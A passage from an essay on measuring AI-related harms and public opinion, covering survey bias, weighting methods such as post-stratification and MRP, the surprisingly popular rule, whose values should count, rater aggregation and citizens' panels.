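Covid vaccination gave researchers another chance to check the accuracy of surveys, because governments counted the doses. In 2021 Valerie Bradley and colleagues, including Meng, compared three American surveys with the official figures. One run with Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A weekly Axios–Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people came much closer to the official figures than either of the larger surveys.

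Both large surveys began with random selection, Facebook from its users and the Census Bureau from its own register of addresses, but few of the people they contacted replied. Both also weighted their results, the Facebook survey by age and gender, and still had errors of 17 and 14 points. Ipsos recruited its panel from randomly chosen addresses and gave internet access to households that lacked it.

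*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared vaccination rates from 34 German surveys with a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and 24 surveys overestimated the rate by a statistically significant amount. But seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated it. Correcting later results for that spring's bias would therefore have made most of them worse.

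If a biased survey overestimates two figures by the same amount, the difference between them is still right. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* repeated the American analysis for India and extended Meng's formula to differences between two averages. The comparisons in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), such as the finding that people early in their careers worried more about losing their jobs than senior workers did, may therefore be more reliable than the percentages themselves. That comparison would still be wrong if worry affected early-career and senior workers' willingness to take part differently.

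### From quotas to doubly robust estimates

The simplest correction is to set quotas before anyone answers, so that the sample has the right mix of, say, ages. For its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans from the polling company YouGov's online panel. YouGov set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity.

Post-stratification corrects the mix afterwards. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, calculates the result for each group, and averages these results using the groups' shares of the population. Suppose heavy users are 20 per cent of a chatbot's users but 80 per cent of the volunteers, and that 20 per cent of heavy users and 5 per cent of light users report some harm. The raw result is

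$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 5 = 17 \text{ per cent},$$

and the post-stratified result is

$$0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 5 = 8 \text{ per cent}.$$

The correction more than halves the estimate but makes it less precise, because each light user's answer now counts 16 times as much as a heavy user's. With 1,000 volunteers, most of the result depends on the 200 light users, and the margin of error is about 2.5 points, compared with 1.7 for a random sample of the same size.

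Post-stratification can't take the result outside the range of the groups' own results. In Anthropic's 81,000 interviews, the share worried about jobs and the economy ran from 15.9 per cent in Central Asia to 24.6 per cent in North America. Any weighting by region would give a total between those two figures. If worried people everywhere were reluctant to be interviewed, weighting by region would do little to correct the result.

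Weighting by group also becomes impractical when many characteristics matter. Two genders, six age bands, four levels of use and 159 countries make 7,632 groups, and most would contain few volunteers or none. A researcher can instead estimate each person's chance of taking part from all the characteristics at once, and weight each answer by one divided by that chance. A volunteer who had a one in 200 chance of taking part would then count as 200 people. Outsiders have to estimate these chances by comparing the volunteers with a good random survey that recorded the same characteristics. A developer can estimate them better because it knows which accounts it invited, which replied and how much each one uses the product. People with a tiny chance of taking part get very large weights, so one unusual respondent can change the result. Researchers often cap the weights to limit this, which introduces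 some bias.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced in 1997, keeps the many small groups but estimates their results with a model. The model pulls the result for a group with little data towards those of similar groups. Suppose one of three volunteers in a group reports harm and the rate in similar groups is 8 per cent. If the model gives the similar groups as much weight as 30 respondents, its estimate is about 10 per cent, compared with 33 per cent from the volunteers alone. The researcher then weights each group's estimate by its share of the population, as before.

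Wei Wang and colleagues used this method in 2015 on people who had answered polls on their Xbox games consoles before the 2012 US presidential election. The sample was 93 per cent male, and 65 per cent of it was under 30, but the corrected estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts. The researchers had sorted people into more than 176,000 groups by age, sex, race, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. How someone voted last time strongly predicts how they will vote next time, and the researchers could get the population's figures from exit polls. Safety research has no question that predicts people's views as well and has population figures as well documented.

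Doubly robust estimates combine a model of people's answers with a model of who takes part. The researcher predicts everyone's answer from their characteristics and averages the predictions over the whole population. She then takes the difference between each volunteer's real and predicted answers, weights it by one divided by that person's chance of taking part, and adds the weighted average of these differences to the average prediction. If the predicted rate of harm is 8 per cent and the weighted volunteers report harm 2 percentage points more often than predicted, the estimate is 10 per cent. The estimate will be about right if at least one of the two models is correct. Yilin Chen, Pengfei Li and Changbao Wu published a version for volunteer samples in 2020.

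### The assumption behind every correction

All these methods assume that, within each group or among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who answered resemble those who didn't. In the post-stratification example, the 8 per cent is right only if the light users who volunteered were as likely to have been harmed as those who ignored the invitation. Even a doubly robust estimate fails if this assumption is false, because both models then leave out the reason people took part.

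The assumption is doubtful when the subject is AI. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that mixes humans and AI. Those who said they would probably join had a more positive attitude to AI (3.63 on the study's scale) than those who said they probably wouldn't (3.13). They were also more often men and leaned further to the right politically. They were no better or worse educated, so weighting by education would correct nothing here. Weighting by attitude to AI would help, but censuses don't record it.

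The Public Record survey has the same difficulty. Of the people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job losses from AI, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't use it at all. Anthropic weighted the results by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, but not by use of AI. If YouGov's online panel had ten percentage points too many daily users and ten too few non-users even after weighting, the survey would understate worry by 1.6 points, more than its stated margin of sampling error of 0.6 points. The actual bias could be smaller or larger. EMI Research Solutions, which supplies survey respondents, found that the share of people using ChatGPT ranged from 26 to 55 per cent depending on the panel.

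The way a survey recruits companies can greatly affect its results. Brookings, an American think tank, describes a comparison by Baily and colleagues (2025) in which the Census Bureau's survey of firms put AI use at about 9 per cent, while one by the consultancy McKinsey put it at about 72 per cent. Baily and colleagues attributed the gap to firm size, because the bureau's representative sample included few large firms and McKinsey's convenience sample included too many. If size were the whole explanation, post-stratifying McKinsey's results by size would close the gap, provided that it had surveyed enough small firms. If a gap remained, the small firms that answered McKinsey were probably keener on AI than other small firms.

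Researchers can't prove the assumption from the volunteers' answers, but they can test how much their estimate depends on it. For the chatbot example, the table shows the estimates if harmed users were more or less likely to take part than unharmed users in the same group.

| Harmed users' chance of taking part, compared with unharmed users in the same group | True share of users harmed |
| --- | --- |
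| Half as likely | 14.3% |
| Equally likely | 8.0% |
| Twice as likely | 4.3% |
| Five times as likely | 1.8% |

The volunteers' answers are the same in all four rows. If harmed people are between half and twice as likely to reply as people who were not harmed, the share is between 4 and 14 per cent. A report that gave only the 8 per cent and a margin of 2.5 points would leave out most of this uncertainty.

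A developer can narrow that range by asking the volunteers about something it already knows for all its users, such as whether they had a conversation after midnight last month. If the weighted survey estimate is 40 per cent and the figure from the logs is 25, the weights have failed on that question and probably on related ones, such as lost sleep. The developer can also compare people who replied at once with people who needed reminders. If 8 per cent of the first group reported harm and 5 per cent of those who replied to the third reminder did, the rate may be even lower among people who never replied. The best check is to pick a few hundred non-respondents at random, try hard to reach them by telephone or with a generous payment, and see whether their answers differ.

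Weighting also can't correct false answers. In the 81,000 interviews, 22.3 per cent of people raised concerns about jobs and the economy, while 64 per cent of Americans in the Public Record survey worried about job losses. The populations differ, but so do the questions, because the interviewer asked openly what could go wrong while YouGov showed people a list of 20 harms. Anthropic acknowledges that its interview results depend on what people happened to mention, that Claude inferred details such as occupation from context, and that structured surveys should confirm the results.

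### Groups that aren't there

To post-stratify, the researcher weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If nobody from a group took part, that means dividing by zero, so no weight can make the sample represent that group. A multilevel model will still produce an estimate for the group, but it will be based on data from other groups. If a chatbot's safeguards fail only in Swahili and every volunteer writes in English, the model will predict that Swahili speakers are as safe as everyone else.

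Having one respondent from a group is hardly better than having none. Only one of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project came from Africa. If that person were weighted to represent all African chatbot users, the estimated African rate of any harm would be either 0 or 100 per cent.

Harm can remove people from the sample. Anthropic invited account holders, so it couldn't reach people who had died or who had deleted their accounts after a breakdown. The company records no characteristic that would identify living, contented users who resemble these missing people.

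The researcher can still calculate how much the missing group could change the overall rate. Suppose the group makes up 10 per cent of the population and the corrected rate of harm among everyone else is 8 per cent. If nobody in the missing group has been harmed, the overall rate is 7.2 per cent, and if everyone has, it is 17.2 per cent. To get a more precise estimate, the researcher has to find some members of that group through purposive sampling.

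### Using both kinds of sample

A purposive sample can reveal a problem but not how common it is, so the natural next step is to run a random survey and use the informants' accounts to decide what to ask. Few people would say yes if asked whether a chatbot had made them delusional, and those still convinced of a discovery they made with one would sincerely say no. Based on interviews and logs from harmed users, a survey could instead ask whether, in the past three months, someone had lost sleep on several nights to talk to a chatbot, hidden the conversations from their family, or contacted an official about something they had worked out with it.

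If about 5 per cent of users have had such an experience, a random sample of some 460 people would measure the share to within two percentage points. Measuring a rarer harm, with a rate of 0.1 per cent, to within 0.05 percentage points would take more than 15,000 people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 5,000 would include only three or four of them.

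A researcher who has learned from informants that harm is concentrated in certain uses of AI can make the search easier by first identifying those users in a random sample, then questioning them in much more depth. According to The Next Web, a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 found that 10 per cent of Americans used chatbots for emotional support and 4 per cent for companionship, which would be about 500 and 200 people in a random sample of 5,000. If 5 per cent of the companionship users had come to serious harm, that would be 0.2 per cent of the population. Both the share of people who use chatbots for companionship and the rate of harm among them have to come from the random sample.

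For rare harms, random recruitment also protects against people who give false answers to collect a payment. If one person in a thousand has been harmed, but 3 per cent of respondents are bogus and half of those tick yes at random, the survey will show a rate of about 1.6 per cent, or 16 times the true rate. Pew Research Center (2026) considers bogus respondents mainly a threat to opt-in polls, which recruit through advertisements, email lists or people enrolling themselves. It says that polls recruited offline by random sampling are generally immune. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* tested trap questions, automatic prescreening and matching to voter files on 11,114 opt-in respondents, and found no easy fix. NORC, a research organisation, reports recent cases in which random surveys found a rate of 5 per cent and non-random ones found 45 to 55 per cent. NORC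 runs a random panel, so it has an interest in the comparison.

Random samples have problems too. Pew Research Center reports a cumulative response rate of 3 per cent for its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, which takes into account everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. At that rate, whether people respond could easily be correlated with what they would say. Pew also has to weight its results, and its stated margin of error is 1.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample of that size. Verasight, a survey company, argues that the type of sample should not determine which surveys people use. This is a fair warning against trusting a survey just because its sample is called random. But a researcher who starts from a random draw knows whom she tried to reach and can go back to some of those who didn't answer.

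Researchers can also ask a random sample and a volunteer sample the same questions to measure the volunteers' bias. GESIS, a German social science institute, set up a panel on digital life this way, with 1,768 people who responded to advertisements on Meta's platforms and 800 from a random national survey. A developer could do the same with its own users, then use the measured bias to correct later volunteer surveys for as long as that bias stayed stable. The German vaccine surveys are a reason to repeat the comparison often.

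Once the developer has both samples, it has to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose 38 per cent of 81,000 volunteers report a worry, and so do 28 of 100 randomly chosen users. Pooling all the answers gives 38.0 per cent, because there are so many more volunteers. Meng argues that small, high-quality sources deserve far more weight than their size suggests. One way to give them more weight is to use the volunteers' result as a starting estimate, or prior, and revise it using the random sample. Arkadiusz Wiśniowski and colleagues proposed such a method in 2020 and found that it made estimates from small random surveys more accurate.

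The researcher first states how far off the volunteers' figure might be. If earlier comparisons suggest a typical error of 8 points, and the random sample has a typical error of 4.5, each result gets a weight of one divided by the square of its error:

$$\frac{38/8^2 + 28/4.5^2}{1/8^2 + 1/4.5^2} \approx 30.4.$$

The combined estimate is about 30 per cent, with a typical error of 3.9 points. The 81,000 volunteers contributed about as much as an extra 32 randomly chosen people would have. If the researcher had assumed a typical error of only 1 point for the volunteers, the estimate would have been 37.5 per cent, so she should publish the error she assumed and the comparisons that support it.

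## Whose judgement should count when informants and the public disagree?

Combining a random sample with a volunteer sample works because both estimate the same number. It doesn't help when specialists think a system is safe and most of the public disagrees, because measuring each group's opinion more accurately doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### How far apart they are

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports how the public and AI experts answered the same questions. In August 2024 the centre surveyed 5,410 American adults from its randomly recruited panel, and between August and October it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States.

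| | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |

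The experts expected much more good from AI overall than the public did, but they were nearly twice as likely to expect truck drivers to lose work. Both groups worried about false information and weak regulation to about the same degree.

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so Pew Research Center compiled a list of people in the US who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, from leading research meetings to trade shows. It emailed 7,933 of them, and 1,013 (13 per cent) completed the survey. So few replied at first that the researchers rewrote the invitation and offered a $25 gift card. They did not weight the answers, because no reliable figures exist on the make-up of the profession, and they warn that the results represent only the people who replied. They still give a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points, which readers could easily assume applies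 to experts in general.

The mix of men and women among the experts affects the result. A positive effect on the country was expected by 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women, so the overall figure of 56 per cent implies that about three quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of each, it would be about 50 per cent, still almost three times the public's 17 per cent.

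Pew Research Center (2026) published a report in June that covers only the public. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 16 per cent of adults expected AI to be good for society and 40 per cent expected it to be bad. The closest successor that covers both groups is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May. In that survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years, almost the same as in 2024. But 42 per cent of the public group also expected this, which shrinks the gap from 39 points to about 16.

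The American public probably hasn't become that much more hopeful. The institute's public group consists of around 1,400 people whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as "especially engaged". People who regularly answer questions about AI may well like it more than others do. Differences in the answer options could also explain part of the change. Even this group agreed with the experts on one question, with about two thirds of each expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

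### Is the disagreement about facts or values?

Whether a developer may train a model on people's writing without asking them is mainly a question of values, so knowledge of machine learning can't settle it. Whether truck drivers will lose work, by contrast, is a question of fact that could be checked in 20 years by counting the jobs. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public about training on people's writing without their permission. Of the practitioners, 31 per cent favoured allowing it, compared with 4 per cent of the public. These percentages are rough, because participants were a convenience sample recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-swapping site. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners have a possible conflict of interest, because easier access to data can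 help their careers. Members of the public have interests too, and some are writers who may lose work to the resulting models.

Most questions about AI policy mix facts and values. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The public may expect larger job losses, or it may care more about security whatever the losses. A survey could test this by asking both groups which measures they would support if, for example, AI removed one job in ten by 2035. If the gap closed, the original disagreement was about the forecast.

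On the factual part of a disagreement, it makes sense to ask what each person has been able to observe, how their earlier claims turned out, and what they stand to gain from a particular answer. Insiders are better placed to know what an unreleased model can do, and affected users to know what happened after the conversation ended. Performance weights are based on track record and need test questions with known answers. A person's interest is harder to weigh. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private companies. The company experts may be protecting their employers, or they may have seen safeguards that the university experts haven't. A person's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check, such as a transcript, and it matters much less once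 they provide it.

### When a minority knows something

A majority vote fails when only a minority has seen the truth. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that can detect this from one question. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more support than people predicted.

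Suppose 40 per cent of respondents say that a model gives dangerous advice, and respondents predicted, on average, that 20 per cent would say so. A majority vote would clear the model. Under the surprisingly popular rule, the answer would be that it does give dangerous advice, because more respondents said so than predicted.

To see why this can work, imagine that the model is either dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, 40 per cent of people will come across evidence of that. If it is safe, 10 per cent will still come across something that looks like evidence. Everyone knows these rates, and everyone starts out thinking there is a one in four chance that the model is dangerous. A person who has seen evidence raises that chance to

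$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.4}{0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 0.1} \approx 0.57,$$

so she says that the model is dangerous. She predicts that $0.57 \times 40 + 0.43 \times 10$, or about 27 per cent, will say the same. A person who has seen nothing lowers the chance to 18 per cent, says that the model is safe, and predicts about 15 per cent. If the model really is dangerous, the average prediction is about 20 per cent and the actual share is 40. If it is safe, the average prediction is about 17 per cent and the actual share is 10. The predictions always lie between the two possible shares because nobody is certain which is the true one, so the correct answer does better than predicted.

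Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgements, including general knowledge, whether skin lesions were malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The art results are the most relevant to rare hazards. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted this shared knowledge once for each of them. Safety experts who all know that most models pass their tests may also lean towards "safe", and a majority vote would exaggerate that tendency.

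The rule can do worse than a majority vote when respondents know little. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which students predicted 216 American football games. The rule got 51.4 per cent right and the majority 53.9. Among the students who scored highest on a football quiz, the rule got 60.2 per cent and the majority 59, a difference of two or three games. In the study of the 2018 US elections, the rule did worse than the majority among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable (72 against 77 per cent) but better among those who did well on a test of political knowledge (83 against 80). A safety panel should therefore test expertise before relying on the rule.

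Self-selection can also distort the rule's result. Suppose only 10 per cent of users think a model is dangerous, but they are six times as likely as other users to answer the survey, so they make up 40 per cent of respondents. If respondents had ordinary users in mind and predicted 20 per cent, the rule will classify the model as dangerous, even though the gap came from who answered the survey. A fake screenshot would have the same effect if it convinced 40 per cent of people and each of them thought few others had seen it. Respondents can also manipulate the result by understating the support they expect for their own answer, though Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honest predictions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found the rule no better than a simple majority for panels of language models.

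The rule doesn't help with questions of value. If 40 per cent of people find a risk unacceptable when everyone expected 20 per cent to, people have misjudged each other's views, but this doesn't show that the 40 per cent are right.

### Patients or the public?

When the disagreement is about values, the main argument for giving affected people more weight is that they bear the harm and know what it is like. Someone who lost a job after weeks of delusion can say how bad that was, whereas people who have never come close to such an experience may readily accept the risk because it falls on others.

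Members of the general public can reply that safety decisions help and harm them too. If a developer makes its chatbot end every conversation about suicide, a widow may lose the only place where she can talk at night about her husband's suicide. Affected users may also have a special interest, such as a lawsuit, or may have adapted to their situation so well that they no longer notice what they lost.

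Health economists have argued for decades about whose judgement should count. To compare treatments, they give each state of health a value, usually between 0 for being dead and 1 for full health, and multiply it by the number of years a person spends in that state. NICE, the body that recommends treatments to the National Health Service in England, uses values from a sample of the general public, who imagine having the condition. Sweden's drug reimbursement agency has preferred values from people who live with the condition.

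Patients often rate their own condition higher than the public does. Suppose the public gives a condition a value of 0.6 and patients give it 0.8. A cure that gives patients 10 years of full health instead of 10 years with the condition is then worth 4 healthy years by the public's values but only 2 by the patients' values. However, a drug that keeps them alive for another 10 years without curing them is worth 6 healthy years by the public's values and 8 by the patients'.

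Patients and the public disagree partly because patients know how they have learned to manage, while the public tends to imagine the first terrible weeks. But some patients may have lowered their expectations, and a health service that relies on their judgement could spend less on them. A man who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year might likewise call his life fine, either because it is or because he has stopped expecting to see friends. Relatives who wrote to the Human Line Project mentioned isolation far more often than users did, so relying on either group alone would be unwise.

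### Who is affected, and how much?

Political philosophers debate a related question about who should have a say in a decision. A common answer is everyone whose interests it affects. In 2007 Robert Goodin argued that this is circular if it means the people affected by the actual decision, because the outcome depends on who was allowed to vote. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates his solution of including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which in practice means nearly everyone in the world. He thinks that including too many people does little harm, because people with no stake, if they vote by their interests, will vote at random and cancel each other out.

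For a chatbot, this is a good argument against consulting only its current users. A developer's decision to keep or remove a feature also affects future users, people who gave up the product after it hurt them, and families who never used it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that a principle that includes everybody cannot settle where to draw a boundary. It adds that if people's claims rest on their interests, it is by no means obvious that their votes should be equal.

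Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, conclude that votes should not be weighted equally. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who wants it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal but pass if votes are proportional to stakes, so that each person gets their way on the decision that matters most to them. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca had proposed giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them, so that nobody gains influence just by having more at stake.

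Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes would, if applied crudely, favour the developer, whose investors may stand to gain or lose billions. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money involved doesn't measure the strength of an interest, and that people with little control over their lives will often have stronger interests. But somebody still has to measure the stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own.

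### How an average hides a warning

Developers already combine people's values when they pay raters to judge a model's outputs, commonly by taking an average or a majority vote. Suppose ten people rate a reply from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful), and the developer removes replies that average 2 or more. Eight raters see little wrong with the reply and give it 1. The other two recognise a threat in a dialect that the eight don't speak, and give it 4. The average is 1.6, so the developer keeps the reply. The developer would remove a reply that all ten found mildly unpleasant and rated 2.

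*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, found this pattern in real ratings. Safety evaluations often use only three to five raters per item and average their scores. In simulated panels of different make-up, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 items as biased that other groups marked safe. Women flagged more items than men for every type of harm, including most of the items that men flagged. A panel of men would therefore have missed many of the women's warnings.

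Experts disagree in this way too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three expert raters judged a chatbot's answers to mental health questions. One was consistently lenient and another consistently strict, with a large gap between them. The strict rater also put more emphasis on cultural context. The average of the three would describe a standard that none of them held. Their scores for the severity of a harm and for its likelihood also had a correlation of 0.91. The raters had apparently not kept the two apart, so a risk estimate that multiplied the scores would count one impression twice.

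*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that such disagreement is often informative, and that developers should preserve it where appropriate. But some disagreement comes from carelessness or misread instructions. Asking dissenters for their reasons and checking whether they rate the item the same way a second time can help identify these cases.

### Rules that can protect a minority

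Suppose people who have had a psychotic episode make up 5 per cent of raters. Eighty per cent of them find a certain reply unacceptable, compared with 10 per cent of the other raters. The developer blocks a reply if more than half of the counted votes are against it.

| Rule | Votes against the reply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per person | 13.5% | Allowed |
| Half of the votes for each group | 45% | Allowed |
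| Either group can veto by majority | 80% in one group | Blocked |
| A named panel of 12, with eight seats for the exposed group | 57% | Blocked |

One vote per person treats everyone alike and works well when people have similar stakes. Population surveys use the same rule after post-stratification, so even a perfectly representative sample would allow this reply. Giving each group a fixed share of the votes multiplies the exposed group's influence by ten, but the reply still passes because one group's strong objection can't outweigh the other's near-unanimous indifference.

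A veto protects the exposed group, and so does a minimum standard, such as a rule that no group's rate of serious harm may exceed a set limit however much other users benefit. Goodin similarly argues that requiring more than a simple majority can protect entrenched minorities in democracies. But each additional veto can block more harmless replies. If 20 groups can each block a reply, and each wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless replies, they will together block about 64 per cent of harmless replies, assuming their mistakes are independent. Developers should probably limit vetoes to severe harms and to groups with a specific reason to know about them.

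The named panel comes from *Jury Learning* (2022), in which Gordon, Patel and colleagues trained a model on records of who gave each label, so that it could predict how each person would judge a new comment. The user specifies a jury, for instance six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system draws matching people from the data, predicts their votes, repeats this many times and reports a typical verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities composed their own juries to identify toxic comments, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as those implicit in the dataset, and 14 per cent of the classifications changed.

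Naming the panel shows whose judgements were counted, which a majority vote hides, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever names it. In the example above, the reply would pass with six seats for the exposed group and be blocked with seven. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict, and a developer should publish that change along with the result. The jurors are predictions of how real people would label something, so the system can't seat a group that never labelled any data.

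### Informants as witnesses

Unlike voting rules, which take people's opinions as they are, a citizens' panel gives ordinary people without a special stake time to learn from the informants before they judge. Organisers typically invite randomly chosen households, then draw the panel by lot from those who accept, in proportions that match the population. Over several days the members question the informants, discuss what they have heard and vote. A man who recovered from a chatbot delusion could describe it to them, a psychiatrist could say how unusual it was, and an engineer could explain what drawbacks a safeguard would have for other users.

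In 2019 two British citizens' juries considered how far AI systems should have to explain their decisions. Each had 18 members, chosen to be broadly representative of the public, and met for five days. After hearing expert witnesses, the jurors chose, for each of four settings, between a more accurate system and one that could better explain its decisions. They gave little support to a single rule for every use. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but valued explanation as much as accuracy or more for screening job applicants and for a decision in criminal justice.

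A panel of thirty-six people can't show what share of the country would agree with its verdict, even if everyone heard the same evidence. The organisers also choose the witnesses and write the scenarios, so a developer that ran its own jury could use those choices to influence the verdict. One harrowing account can also easily sway jurors more than a statistic. The panel should therefore hear how common the harm is as well as hearing from the witness who suffered it, and should be able to call its own witnesses.

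A more basic objection is that none of this matters if the developer can ignore the outcome. The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made this argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She placed consultation on the fourth of eight rungs, under the heading of tokenism, because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. Worse, the powerful can then say that they listened. A company could invite harmed users to a workshop, change nothing, and cite the workshop in its safety report.

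One reply is that advice can matter without formal power. The two juries were part of a project by Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, whose 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions tells organisations to consider the context. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion had no power to change the law, but its recommendations led to a 2018 referendum in which 66 per cent voted to lift the constitutional ban. Consultation can also be useful, whoever holds the power, when it uncovers a hazard that the developer wants to fix.

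But these examples depended on institutions that chose to act. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without a filter". The government then dropped or weakened many of them, and in 2021 the convention's members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

A better reply is to give a panel limited, specific powers. In Belgium's German-speaking community, where citizens drawn by lot have advised the parliament since 2019, politicians must respond to the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. Before a panel meets, an AI developer could commit to doing the same by a set deadline, and an outside body could publish the replies. The developer could also let the panel delay a feature's release until the company had answered a specific safety question. Developers are unlikely to volunteer for this while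 their competitors don't, so a regulator would probably have to require it.
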